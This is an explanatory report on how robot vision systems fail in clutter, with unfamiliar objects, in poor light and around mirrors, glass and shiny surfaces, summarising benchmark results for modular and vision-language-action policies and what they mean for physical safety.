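# How robot vision fails around confusing objects and in poor light, and what that means for physical safety

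## How does a robot turn camera images into movement?

Robot vision is the use of cameras and related sensors to guide a machine's movements. Factory arms use it to find parts in a bin, delivery robots use it to avoid pedestrians, and humanoids (robots with roughly human bodies) use it to pick up household objects. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) date the shift from fixed if-then rules to robots that learn from experience to the 2010s. Roboticists call the learned program that turns a robot's observations into its next movements a policy. This report covers failures in ordinary use, caused by clutter, reflections, unfamiliar objects or bad light, rather than failures caused by images made to deceive a machine.

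As a simple example, a robot arm at a kitchen table is told to put the cup on the tray.

### From the cup to the pixels

Lamplight bounces off the cup, passes through the camera's lens and lands on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell adds up the light that reaches it during the exposure, the time the camera spends collecting light for each image. Anything that moves during the exposure therefore looks blurred. The sensor also adds noise, and its electronics round each reading to one of a limited set of numbers.

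A processor inside the camera then turns these readings into a colour picture. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, it typically fills in the colours that each cell did not measure, corrects for the tint of the lighting, suppresses noise, adjusts the contrast and compresses the result. After these steps, doubling the light no longer doubles the pixel value.

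Most work on robot learning starts from the finished picture and treats the camera's processing as neutral. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *RawVLA* by changing only the processing in simulation, while keeping the scene, task and robot fixed. Exposure mattered most. Policies did well within a limited range around the default setting, but their performance collapsed when the picture was far too dark or too bright. Coarsely rounding the colour values had surprisingly little effect, and many policies held steady with only three bits (eight brightness levels) per colour.

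The camera's images can also fail to show a change in the room's lighting. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), experimenters cut the light on a small robot arm more than elevenfold, but the recorded images came out barely darker. They measured the light in lux, the unit for how much light falls on a surface (a well-lit office has about 500). A light meter reading from the room therefore doesn't show how dark the camera's images are.

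A fixed scene camera shows the whole workspace, including the cup, tray and arm, but the arm can block its view at the moment of the grasp. A wrist camera, mounted near the gripper, shows the cup up close but leaves out most of the table. Humanoids usually have cameras on the head or torso as well. To combine these views, the robot needs proprioception, its own measurement of its joint and gripper positions. Without it, software that locates a cup 20 centimetres in front of the wrist camera cannot calculate the cup's position on the table.

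An ordinary picture contains no direct measurement of distance, so many robots add a depth sensor. A stereo camera has two lenses a known distance apart, so the same point on the cup appears in slightly different places in the two pictures. Depth equals the focal length (in pixels) times the lens spacing, divided by that shift. With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 6 centimetres apart, a shift of 60 pixels puts the cup 60 centimetres away, and an error of one pixel in matching the pictures changes that estimate by about a centimetre. Time-of-flight cameras and lidar send out light and calculate distance from its return. Shiny and transparent surfaces can disrupt both methods.

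### From the pixels to a plan

Engineers have two main ways of getting from these measurements to a movement. In a modular design, separate programs detect the objects, estimate their shapes and plan a path, and each passes its result to the next. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, describe a recent system of this type. Given the cup and the tray, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The wrist camera takes one stereo pair of pictures, and a model turns the pair into a depth map.
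2. Another model proposes ways to grip things, using the cloud of three-dimensional points that the depth map yields.
3. A vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text together, puts boxes around the cup and the tray and converts the instruction into a goal: cup on tray.
4. A further model traces each object's outline, and software wraps the points inside it in a simple solid shape.
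5. A planner searches for a grip and a collision-free path, if need be by first moving an obstacle aside, and outputs a complete timed trajectory.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs robot movements, with no hand-overs between separate stages. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ contains the images, the instruction and the proprioception at time t, and Aₜ is a "chunk", a short run of future actions. *Rho* (2026) notes that predicting several actions at once can reduce compounding error, the build-up of small mistakes from one step to the next. Developers usually start from a vision-language model that has already learned from web data, then train it on demonstrations by robots under human control. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model in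 which a backbone of 552 billion parameters encodes the images and instruction, and a separate action head turns the result into continuous movement. Most recent VLAs are much smaller, with between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

If the cup ends up on the floor, an engineer can check a modular system's depth map, boxes, outlines, solid shapes and planned path to find which was wrong. Shen and colleagues did this for the 55 failures in their 173 trials, and traced 31 to grasping, 13 to the reconstructed shapes, 6 to object detection and 5 to the planner. Because a bad depth map can cause errors in the later stages, engineers still need a rule for deciding which stage was at fault. *NovaPlan* (2026) attributes each failure to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot use, and by that rule 3D object tracking and depth estimation failed most often.

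Engineers can inspect the images and instructions that go into a vision-language-action model (VLA) and the motor commands that come out, but often can't read any step in between, such as the identification of a cup. *Mind2Act World* (2026) therefore inferred the causes of failure from video and scoring records. It tested two end-to-end policies, each a single trained model that goes from image to action, and attributed 27.7% and 32.8% of their failures to perception or reasoning. The paper warns that scoring records alone would overstate such errors, because a misremembered object is easier to spot in those records than a motor fault is on video. These figures are useful, but less certain than direct evidence such as a hole in a depth map.

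Some designs fall in between. Kadam and Parsa describe VLAs that produce a written subtask, a path across the image or a depth estimate before they move. They also mention two general Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which control robot arms by writing and running code. A person can read these outputs and the code, but readable systems can still perform poorly. In *GeoMind* (2026), a test of spatial understanding, the modular systems also had low success rates.

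### From the plan to the table

Both designs end at the motor controller, which compares the commanded joint positions or speeds with the measured ones and drives the motors to reduce the difference. It usually does this far more often than the policy issues a new prediction. Shen and colleagues found that path-following errors of less than a centimetre can ruin a grasp, and they tuned their controller to stay within 5 millimetres of the path.

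The controller has no information about cups, so it follows a command to the wrong place as accurately as a command to the right one. If something blocks the arm, the gap between target and measurement remains, and the controller may keep driving the motor until a limit stops it. Force and touch sensors can detect the contact, but only after it has happened.

A rollout is one attempt at a task, real or simulated, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task. In 165 rollouts of each system, Shen and colleagues counted 98 successes for their modular system and 55 for π0.5-DROID, a VLA trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. The VLA did slightly better on the simplest tasks, completing 27 of 40 rollouts against 22 for the modular system. An outside team ran 15 of the 28 scenes, but the designers ran others themselves. The comparison also tested only one system of each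 type, so it does not settle which design is better in general.

A success rate also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used, such as a different table, a different lamp, or a cup in an unusual spot. Kadam and Parsa report that two well-known VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, scored above 90% on a standard simulated test but fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, even though the images were not degraded.

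### Four things that people confuse

People often use "vision failure" to mean a degraded image, a perception error, an unsafe movement or harm. Each can lead to the next, but does not always. Suppose the cup stands under a strong lamp and casts a dark, cup-shaped shadow on the table.

The camera sets a poor exposure, and the dark side of the cup merges with the shadow. The result is a degraded image, one that has lost or distorted information about the scene. If the gripper still moves toward the cup, the degraded image has not caused a movement error.

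If the system instead mistakes the shadow's position for the cup's, it has made a perception error, meaning a wrong estimate of the scene. A closer view from the wrist camera may correct the estimate in time. In a VLA there may be no explicit estimate to check, so an observer has to infer the error from where the gripper goes.

If the error isn't corrected, the gripper comes down on the shadow. It may close on air above the bare table, in which case the attempt fails without endangering anyone. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) documents much the same behaviour on a mirrored tabletop, where policies closed and lifted the gripper with nothing in it. The movement becomes unsafe when it breaks a limit on force, speed or distance, for instance if the fingers press hard into the table or come down on somebody's hand.

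Harm is the injury or damage itself, and an unsafe movement may not cause any. The person may pull their hand away, or a force limit may stop the arm before it hurts anyone. *Physical AI* and Yang and colleagues both stress that a wrong output earlier in the process causes no physical harm if an independent safeguard catches it.

The sequence can also begin partway along. A policy can misinterpret the shadow even when the image is sharp. A robot that has located everything correctly can still swing a full cup of coffee past someone's face before setting it on the tray. This is an unsafe success, a rollout that completes the task but breaks a safety limit, and it still counts toward the success rate. Evidence about one of the four is therefore weak evidence about the others, and much of the research on robot vision measures only whether the robot completed the task.

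### Why a robot is not an image classifier

A robot's mistake changes the next picture it takes, because the mistaken movement shifts the camera, the arm and perhaps the cup. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, can label one photograph wrongly without affecting the next.

Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a knock shifts the camera mount on a mobile robot, making an obstacle appear farther from the planned path than it is. The planner therefore leaves too little room. As the robot turns, the obstacle drops out of view, so later planning relies on the early, wrong estimate, which no new image can correct. A collision monitor that uses the same estimate may also approve the route. A second camera with a different view could interrupt this sequence. So could a proximity sensor that does not share the fault, if it reacts while the robot still has room to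 stop.

Delays make this worse. Some robots pause while the model computes its next chunk of actions. Others, as Kadam and Parsa explain, carry on with the current chunk, which makes the motion smoother but means the arm is acting on an older picture. *Physical AI* gives the arithmetic. At 50 commands a second, each command lasts 20 milliseconds, so a 100-millisecond request to the model spans five commands. A gripper moving at half a metre a second covers 5 centimetres in that time. A chunk of 50 commands lasts a full second, and all 50 can be based on a single observation of the scene.

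A camera image can be out of date by the time the robot acts on it, even if it was accurate when taken. A robot can check that a corridor is clear, and a person can step into it before the robot has finished moving. The important measure is how old the image is when the motors act on it. Even a fast model may be using old images if frames are waiting in a queue.

Taking new images during a task still helps, because it lets a robot retry a grasp that slips. The modular system of Shen and colleagues cannot do this because it takes images only at the start. When the task was to put red cubes on a plate, it succeeded in one of five rollouts, while the VLA, which takes in new images 15 times a second, succeeded in all five. Such recovery depends on the later images being better than the first, which is not guaranteed near a mirror or in a dark room.

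## Why do clutter and unfamiliar objects confuse robots?

A robot can misjudge a scene even in good light and with a sharp image. Suppose the kitchen table now holds a kettle, a sugar bowl and a juice carton as well as the cup and the tray. These extra objects are distractors, which means they are irrelevant to the task. The kettle may hide half of the cup, or the gripper may close on the sugar bowl because it is shaped much like the cup. If the robot learned the task on a tidy table, it may also reach for where the cup stood then.

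Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, measured the overall effect of clutter in simulation by scattering up to 12 household objects around the target. The VLA π0 completed 71% of its rollouts in the original scenes and 47% in the cluttered ones. The success rates of two other VLAs also fell, CogACT's from 74% to 48% and SpatialVLA's from 59% to 24%. Success dropped over the first five distractors and then stayed roughly level. The policies often failed in different scenes, and at least one of the three succeeded in about 67% of scenes.

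### When one object hides another

Occlusion means that one object blocks the camera's view of another. The visible part may lack the features that identify the object, such as a cup's handle. Rasouli and colleagues excluded scenes in which distractors hid more than half of the target. Even so, success rates fell steeply with slight occlusion and levelled off only when distractors covered about 20% of the target. SpatialVLA's success rate fell to zero at the highest level of occlusion.

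The success figures in their summary table look like shares of all rollouts rather than separate success rates for scenes with and without occlusion. The figures for π0, 35% without occlusion and 12% with it, add up to its overall success rate of 47%, and the same holds for the other policies. A reader therefore can't use them to compare the two groups of scenes.

Researchers knew about the problem before VLAs existed. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it into another and moved it across the picture in small steps. At each position they ran an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. The detector often missed an elephant pasted into a living room, and in one position it labelled the elephant a chair. Across 29 pictures, and by a fairly loose criterion, the pasted object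 disrupted detection of the original objects at 21% of positions. Occlusion explained most of the errors, but the figure was still 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original objects.

Rosenfeld and colleagues traced one such error, in which a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra, to neighbouring pixels. A detector computes each label from a rectangular patch of image features, which also contains background and parts of other objects. The label stayed the same when they blanked out everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat. When they then put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog". The study is better evidence of how such errors arise than of how often they occur today, because it used old detectors and pasted objects, which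 have unnaturally sharp edges.

### Look-alikes

In a cluttered scene a policy has to choose between several plausible objects. Rasouli and colleagues saw grippers pick up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and a blue tin of meat instead of a green drink can. On a real arm, π0 sometimes went for the wrong object with a single distractor on the table. (A reflection can act as a look-alike too, with no object where it appears to be.)

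In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well robots chose an object separately from how well they handled it. In simulation, they recorded whether the gripper came close to the correct object, whether it grasped the object and whether it finished the task. The table compares the original tasks with a group of tasks that included distractors.

| Policy | Reached the right object | Grasped it | Finished the task |
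|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 99% → 83% | 78% → 61% | 48% → 25% |
| SpatialVLA | 100% → 62% | 59% → 43% | 40% → 19% |
| Magma | 97% → 84% | 58% → 41% | 29% → 18% |

The two groups contain different tasks, so distractors may not explain the whole difference. Still, π0 came close to the right object in most of the cluttered rollouts and then failed, so picking the wrong object is only part of the problem.

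An object can also confuse a robot by resembling something mentioned in the instruction. Fang and colleagues asked for a carrot by describing it as a rabbit's favourite vegetable. Policies seldom disturbed another object when given this description alone, or when the instruction named the carrot and distractors stood nearby. Wrong-object attempts rose sharply when the indirect description was used with a toy rabbit present, especially for the fine-tuned π0. An orange placed near a carton of orange juice misled every policy they tested. They counted an attempt whenever any other object moved during the rollout, so some may have been accidental knocks.

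### Detectors with a fixed list of labels

Many modular systems begin with a detector trained to recognize a fixed list of object types. For each region of the image, it scores every type on the list and reports the best match if the score is high enough. If garlic presses aren't on the list, the detector may label one "scissors" or draw no box around it at all. A missing box is more dangerous if the path planner relies on boxes to find obstacles, because the planner will treat the space as empty. Detectors can also miss objects that are on the list, as the 2018 detectors sometimes did with elephants.

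Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, found that programs that outline objects without a fixed list of object types often cut a single object into several pieces. A fixed-list model outlined groceries more cleanly, but it outlined the robot's own arm and gripper unreliably because its training had not covered them. The team ended up training a smaller model on a mixture of robot images and household photographs.

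VLAs don't choose from a list of labels, and unfamiliar objects seem to cause them fewer problems than one might expect. The policies that Fang and colleagues tested generally grasped a drink can, which was absent from the fine-tuning data, more often than a carrot, which was common in it. The object's shape apparently mattered more than its novelty. Changing only where the object had to be placed, for instance from a plate to a keyboard, could shift the grasp rate by as much as 40 points, although the grasp should have been identical.

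*CLAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a real two-armed robot picked familiar and unfamiliar objects. With unfamiliar objects, π0's success rate fell from 85% to 65%, and that of its successor, π0.5, fell from 90% to 80%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so π0.5 lost only two picks. In a larger simulated test, described below, π0.5 dropped by less than one percentage point when the target was an unfamiliar example of the object named in the instruction.

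### Remembering where the target usually stands

If the cup is to the left of the tray in every demonstration, a policy can do well in training by always reaching left. Researchers call this positional bias. A test won't reveal it if the cup is still on the left.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, and changes one aspect of the scene, the robot or the instruction at a time. It tests ten models from 2024 and 2025, including three versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained form of OpenVLA. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models, and the last column is the average over all ten.

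| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | π0 | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 90.6 |
| Scene camera's position or angle | 1.1 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 28.5 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 30.5 |
| Image noise and blur | 19.3 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 50.8 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 60.9 |
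| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 61.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 |
| Background textures | 25.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.5 |

Moving the camera or the robot hurt performance by far the most. Some changes were large, with the camera moved to as much as twice its original distance from the scene, although the paper describes its changes as modest. Combining two changes also hurt OpenVLA-OFT more than their separate effects would predict, which matters because a new kitchen usually differs from the old one in several ways at once.

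The layout category combines two very different changes. In some variants, Fei and colleagues added objects from a pool of 416 distractors, and in others they moved or turned the target. Five of the models, including π0, performed almost as well with distractors added. Moving the target caused a large drop in performance, which Fei and colleagues interpret as positional bias. The drop is consistent with the collapse in performance that Kadam and Parsa report after small shifts in object position.

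Another possible explanation is that a moved target requires a reach the policy may never have been trained on, so it might locate the object correctly and still fail to pick it up. That would match the failed grasps that Fang and colleagues saw near the right object.

On one group of tasks, the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the normal one. Fei and colleagues also asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always called for the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Both objects were in the scene, so the policy had learned to repeat a movement associated with that scene, largely regardless of the request.

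The policies did use the camera images, however, rather than just replaying movements. When Fei and colleagues replaced every image with a black one, the success rate fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the scene camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts using the wrist camera alone.

They use this result to explain why several models coped well with changed lighting. They argue that new lighting mainly alters the wide scene view, while the wrist camera keeps a fairly stable close-up of the object's shape and the point of contact. The best support comes from the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT in the table. When the lighting changed, the version with a wrist camera lost 11 points and the version without one lost 27. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which also use only a scene camera, lost between 50 and 72 points, but they differ from the others in many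 other ways. The explanation remains an inference, because the black-image tests show that the wrist view is useful but do not show that its image stays stable under new lighting.

More varied training helped a great deal with some changes. Fei and colleagues retrained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its overall score on the finished benchmark of 10,030 variants rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera and from 68.7% to 77.6% with a changed layout, but it was still only 30.3% with a changed starting pose.

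Newer policies score far higher on this benchmark than the original ten, the best of which reached 69.6%. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6% for a fairly small model with 2.4 billion parameters. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model and about two points less for π0.5. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for ABot-M0, which had no extra training on the altered scenes. Teams train their models differently before the test, so the ranking is only approximate.

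The improvement is also uneven. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports 89.9% for changed layouts but 41.5% for moved cameras, and *ΔWAM* reaches 60.9% for moved cameras. The high layout scores suggest that positional bias has weakened, at least in these simulated tasks. A robot may still fail if its scene camera is knocked out of place.

### Why some tests find distractors harmless

Distractors had little effect in LIBERO-Plus, which is hard to reconcile with other results. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) placed two distractors, a red book and a colourful toy tower, in front of a real robot that had to turn on a lamp, dispense soap and fold shorts. They tested three vision encoders, the part of a policy that turns images into features, and kept the rest of the policy design and the training data the same. Average success fell from 81%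 to 53% with their own encoder, from 52% to 10% with MVP, and from 36% to 28% with a third. Each task had only 12 trials, but the drop for MVP is too large to be explained by chance.

Similarity can't explain the confusion, since a book doesn't look like a lamp or a pair of shorts. Occlusion is also unlikely to be the main cause, because the experimenters placed both objects in clear view and moved them between trials.

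Training data is a better explanation. The demonstrations that Sharma and colleagues used contained no distractors, whereas policies trained on LIBERO see scenes that already contain irrelevant objects, such as the tomato sauce beside the soup. Positional bias may also help here. A policy that reaches for a position learned in training will still succeed when a kettle appears somewhere else, and that success can be mistaken for good object recognition.

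Vo and colleagues trained several VLAs on 2,000 real demonstrations, each with one grocery item next to a bin. Because the only item on the table was always the right one, the policies learned to grab whatever was there, regardless of the instruction. If the instruction named mustard and the table held only ketchup, they picked up the ketchup, often in more than 75% of attempts. Every policy completed at least 80% of rollouts with no distractors, but π0 completed only 5% with four.

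Their remedy, OBEYED-VLA, edits the images before they reach the policy:

1. A program outlines every object in the scene camera's image, and a vision-language model selects the ones that the instruction calls for.
2. The same vision-language model uses cropped pictures of those objects to find them again in the wrist camera's image.
3. Software blanks out everything else and converts what remains into an estimated depth map, which removes colour and texture.
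4. The VLA learns from edited versions of the same tidy demonstrations.

This raised π0's success from 5% to 85% with four distractors. When every object was unfamiliar, success rose from 11% to 78%. Most of the gain came from blanking out irrelevant objects. Without matching objects between cameras or using depth, this step raised success to 71% with four distractors and 57% with unfamiliar objects. Depth helped mainly with unfamiliar objects. When the requested item was missing, the edited policies correctly left the objects on the table alone about 95% of the time, compared with about 40% for the best unedited policy.

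This experiment helps to separate confusion from obstruction, because Vo and colleagues removed the distractors only from the images and left them on the table. Most of the original loss must therefore have come from how the policy processed the picture. The method slowed a single prediction from 0.15 seconds to between 0.62 and 0.78, though a complete rollout took only about 13% longer after some optimisation. It also made mistakes in very dense clutter, where the outlining program could merge neighbouring objects or include the object in front of a half-hidden target.

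*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tested how training data affects performance in clutter. It trained copies of π0.5 on equal numbers of simulated household demonstrations and varied only how many of the scenes contained distractors. The copy trained on tidy scenes succeeded in 71.2% of tidy rollouts and 23.8% of cluttered ones. The copy trained on cluttered scenes succeeded in 66.7% of tidy rollouts and 55.4% of cluttered ones. Training on cluttered scenes therefore reduced the drop in success rate from 47 points to 11. A copy trained on an even mixture did better overall, at 77.9% in tidy scenes and 50.2% in cluttered ones.

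That comparison can't show whether the policy learned to recognise the target better or to steer around obstacles, because Li and colleagues deliberately placed distractors in the arm's path and the cluttered demonstrations included detours around them. According to their comparison of benchmarks, LIBERO-Plus has no such obstacles, which may be another reason its distractors do so little harm.

Based on these experiments, training data is the best explanation for most of the disagreement. Similarity helps determine which wrong object the robot picks up, and occlusion makes recognition harder even for a well-trained policy. Training on cluttered scenes doesn't remove the problem entirely. When Rasouli and colleagues added 45 cluttered demonstrations per skill to a real robot's training, success rose from 47% to 65%, but about a third of rollouts still failed. None of these studies varied similarity,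 occlusion and training data independently in the same set-up, so nobody can yet say how much each contributes.

### The right object, but a collision on the way

Success rates can also make clutter look safer than it is. Li and colleagues counted a collision whenever the robot moved another object by more than a centimetre, turned it by more than about six degrees, or kept pressing on furniture with a force above 10 newtons. With π0.5 trained on the full mixture of tidy and cluttered scenes, clutter reduced the success rate only from 70% to 61%, but raised the share of runs with a collision from 12% to 32%. Success without any collision fell from 66% to 48%, so roughly a fifth of the successful runs in clutter involved a collision.

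Most of the drop in performance appeared with six distractors, the smallest number tested, and increasing the number to 15 had little further effect. Unfamiliar obstacles barely changed the success rate. Rasouli and colleagues recorded collisions in 84% of π0's trials in clutter in their own simulation, but they counted any contact with a distractor, however light, as a collision.

Cleaning up the image can also create a collision risk. OBEYED-VLA blanks out the kettle so that the policy won't grasp it, but the policy then has no information about the kettle when it moves the arm across the table. Vo and colleagues measured whether the robot handled the right object, not whether it hit others, and they leave obstacle avoidance to future work. For now, a robot using this method would need a separate collision check that uses the unedited images or a depth sensor.

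## Why do mirrors, glass and shiny surfaces mislead robots?

A depth sensor can check for obstacles that a robot's control policy overlooks, but it works much better on cardboard or wood than on a drinking glass, a steel kettle or a mirror. Colour cameras have trouble with these surfaces too, because the reflection of a cup can look like a real cup.

### What happens to the light

Depth sensors work best on matte surfaces, which scatter light in all directions, so some of it reaches the sensor from almost any viewing angle. Most of the light that reaches the sensor comes straight from the point being measured. A mirror reflects each ray in a single direction, and clear glass lets most of the light through. Glossy surfaces scatter some light and reflect the rest like a mirror.

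When a stereo camera photographs a glass cup, both pictures mostly show the wall behind it, so the software may match the wall's texture and output the wall's distance instead of the cup's. If it finds nothing to match, it leaves a gap in the depth map. A highlight on a steel kettle appears at a slightly different place on the metal for each lens, so the calculated point can lie in front of or behind the real surface.

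Some cameras project a pattern of infrared dots and calculate distance from where the dots appear in the image. *Kinect Range Sensing* (2015), which compares two Microsoft depth cameras, explains that a highly reflective surface can reflect the dots onto other objects. A surface at a flat angle to the camera may give no reading.

In a time-of-flight camera, light that bounces off several surfaces returns late and mixes with the direct return in each pixel, which usually makes the surface seem too far away. A pixel at the edge of an object can also mix light from the object and the background, creating a "flying pixel", a point in the empty space between them. According to *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (2019), dark materials often leave holes in the depth image because they return too little light.

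Lidar pulses can pass through a glass door and reflect off the corridor beyond. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that lidar detects glass reliably only at close range and nearly head-on. At other angles, the glass may reflect the pulse onto a person. If the light returns by the same route, the lidar records a "ghost" of that person behind the glass.

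Mirrors are especially misleading because different kinds of sensor can give the same wrong position for an object. Suppose a sensor that measures distance by timing light pulses faces a mirror one metre away, and a cup stands 30 centimetres in front of the mirror. A pulse that reaches the cup by way of the mirror and returns by the same route travels about 1.3 metres each way, so the sensor places a cup 30 centimetres behind the mirror. A stereo camera gives the same position, because the reflection appears there from both lenses.

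### Is a wrong distance worse than a gap?

Software can respond to a gap in the depth data by slowing the arm or taking another picture, but a wrong distance that looks plausible won't trigger either response. Chen (2026), in *Why robots still struggle to see the real world*, argues that a perception failure that looks confident is often more dangerous than a visible one. Chen works for Orbbec, which sells depth cameras, but independent research supports the point. *DeepToF* (2018) notes that a depth map distorted by multiple bounces of light keeps its overall structure, so it still looks right. *Bayesian Time-of-Flight for Realtime Shape, Illumination and Albedo* (2015) describes a large depth error that neither the system's uncertainty estimate nor its separate validity check flagged.

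*When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how false distances affect vision-language models' judgments about movement, using 1,011 images containing mirrors, glass, water and other reflective surfaces. On questions about whether a movement would risk a collision, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 52.6% with the colour picture alone and 36.0% with the depth map added.

False distances may not explain the whole drop, because marking the mirror's outline on the colour picture also lowered the collision score, to 45.7%, without adding any distances. In a control with 10,000 questions about ordinary scenes, adding depth changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, but those questions were about spatial relations rather than collisions.

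Missing depth readings can also badly affect a robot's performance. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured the errors of a real wrist camera and reproduced them in simulation. At the robot's working distance, the camera's random error was only about 0.2 millimetres, but 16% of its pixels had no reading. A complete depth map raised the success rate for picking up a cube by about ten percentage points over colour images alone. Most of that gain survived random noise at twenty times the camera's level, but missing pixels at the camera's normal rate eliminated the gain.

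Each depth map came with a mask marking the missing pixels. Swapping in the depth map from another scene barely affected policies trained on maps with gaps, which suggests they had learned to ignore depth. Policies trained on complete maps continued to use depth when gaps appeared later, and one fell 27 points below a policy that had never had a depth sensor.

These results don't contradict Chen's warning, because the simulated noise was random at each pixel and did not include systematic errors, such as a whole patch of readings that give the distance to the wall behind a glass.

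A gap in the data is safer than a wrong distance only if the planner treats the missing area as unknown rather than empty. In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025), a drone's standard mapping software left a hole where a glass door stood, and the planner chose a path straight through it. The researchers did not let the drone fly that path. With their own software, the drone touched the suspected pane to confirm it was there, then flew over the door frame.

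### What a mirror does to a robot policy

Mirrors also mislead policies that don't use depth. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, a November 2026 study from Peking University, tested five policies that received only colour images and proprioception. It added mirrors to RoboDojo, an existing benchmark, and used eight simulated tasks, including folding clothes, inserting tubes and stacking blocks.

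Each task had four versions: no mirror, one upright mirror at the edge of the table, two upright mirrors at right angles, and a mirrored tabletop. The objects and the robot started in the same positions each time, and no policy had extra training with mirrors. Four of the five policies were trained for robot control, and each made 120 attempts per version. The fifth was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which made 40. It moved the arms by sending target positions to a motion planner and received new images after each movement.

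The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column gives the share of rollouts in which the robot touched a mirror.

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop (points) | Touched one mirror / two mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 10.8 | 55.0 / 85.0 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 40.6 | 49.2 / 47.5 |
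| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 / 28.3 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 27.5 / 30.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 56.7 | 12.5 / 45.0 |

The study describes three kinds of failure. In a collision, the robot touches the mirror, whether or not it then completes the task. In phantom targeting, it moves toward a reflected object instead of the real one. In spatial mislocalisation, it aims at the wrong place for a real object without clearly heading for the reflection. The researchers inferred the last two from the robot's movements.

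An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so a repeat test of WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 replaced the mirrors with matte panels of the same size in the same positions. With two mirrors, WALL-OSS failed in 25 rollouts where it succeeded with the matching panels, and the reverse happened twice. For Awomo-0.5, the counts were 42 and 3. The differences were smaller with one mirror, where the counts were 9 and 4 for WALL-OSS and 16 and 7 for Awomo-0.5.

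In some set-ups, the robot failed with the mirror but succeeded both with the panel and with nothing there. In 50% to 88% of these failures, the robot touched neither the mirror nor the panel. Direct contact therefore can't explain all of them, although the numbers are small (the 88% is 7 failures out of 8).

The control also suggests that most of the drop in success with a single mirror came from the presence of a panel rather than from reflections. Assuming both comparisons used the same mirror rollouts, the counts imply that WALL-OSS succeeded about 26% of the time with one matte panel, 22% with one mirror and 68% with neither. For Awomo-0.5, the figures are 23%, 16% and 61%. Reflections mattered much more in the other set-up, where WALL-OSS succeeded about 34% of the time with two panels and 15% with two mirrors, and Awomo-0.5 about 39% and 7%.

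The mirrored tabletop gives clearer evidence about reflections because it adds no obstacle. In a separate test on three tasks, VPP2's success rate fell from 98% on the ordinary table to 4% on the mirrored one. The robot closed its gripper on nothing and lifted it in 43 of 45 attempts on the mirrored table, and in none on the ordinary table. The study did not include an unfamiliar matte table, so novelty may explain part of the drop, as new background textures alone also lowered success in LIBERO-Plus.

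In another test, a T-shaped block sat against the mirror, so that the block and its reflection formed a single shape, and the robot had to push it clear. In one arrangement VPP2 touched the mirror about 12 times per rollout and barely moved the block, apparently because the mirror blocked a push that would otherwise have worked. Letting the simulated arm pass through the mirror raised success from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5. An observer could easily have concluded that the joined shape had confused the policy, but covering the join with a matte patch didn't help.

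Astra pushed the block clear in all 15 of its rollouts, often by changing course after touching the mirror. This probably helps explain why its success rate fell the least in the main test even though it touched the mirrors most often. With two mirrors present, it touched a mirror in 34 of 40 rollouts, so its success rate is a poor measure of how safely it moved. The study doesn't report how hard the contacts were, so some may have been harmless. It also didn't test Astra with matte panels, so it is unclear whether reflections caused the contacts.

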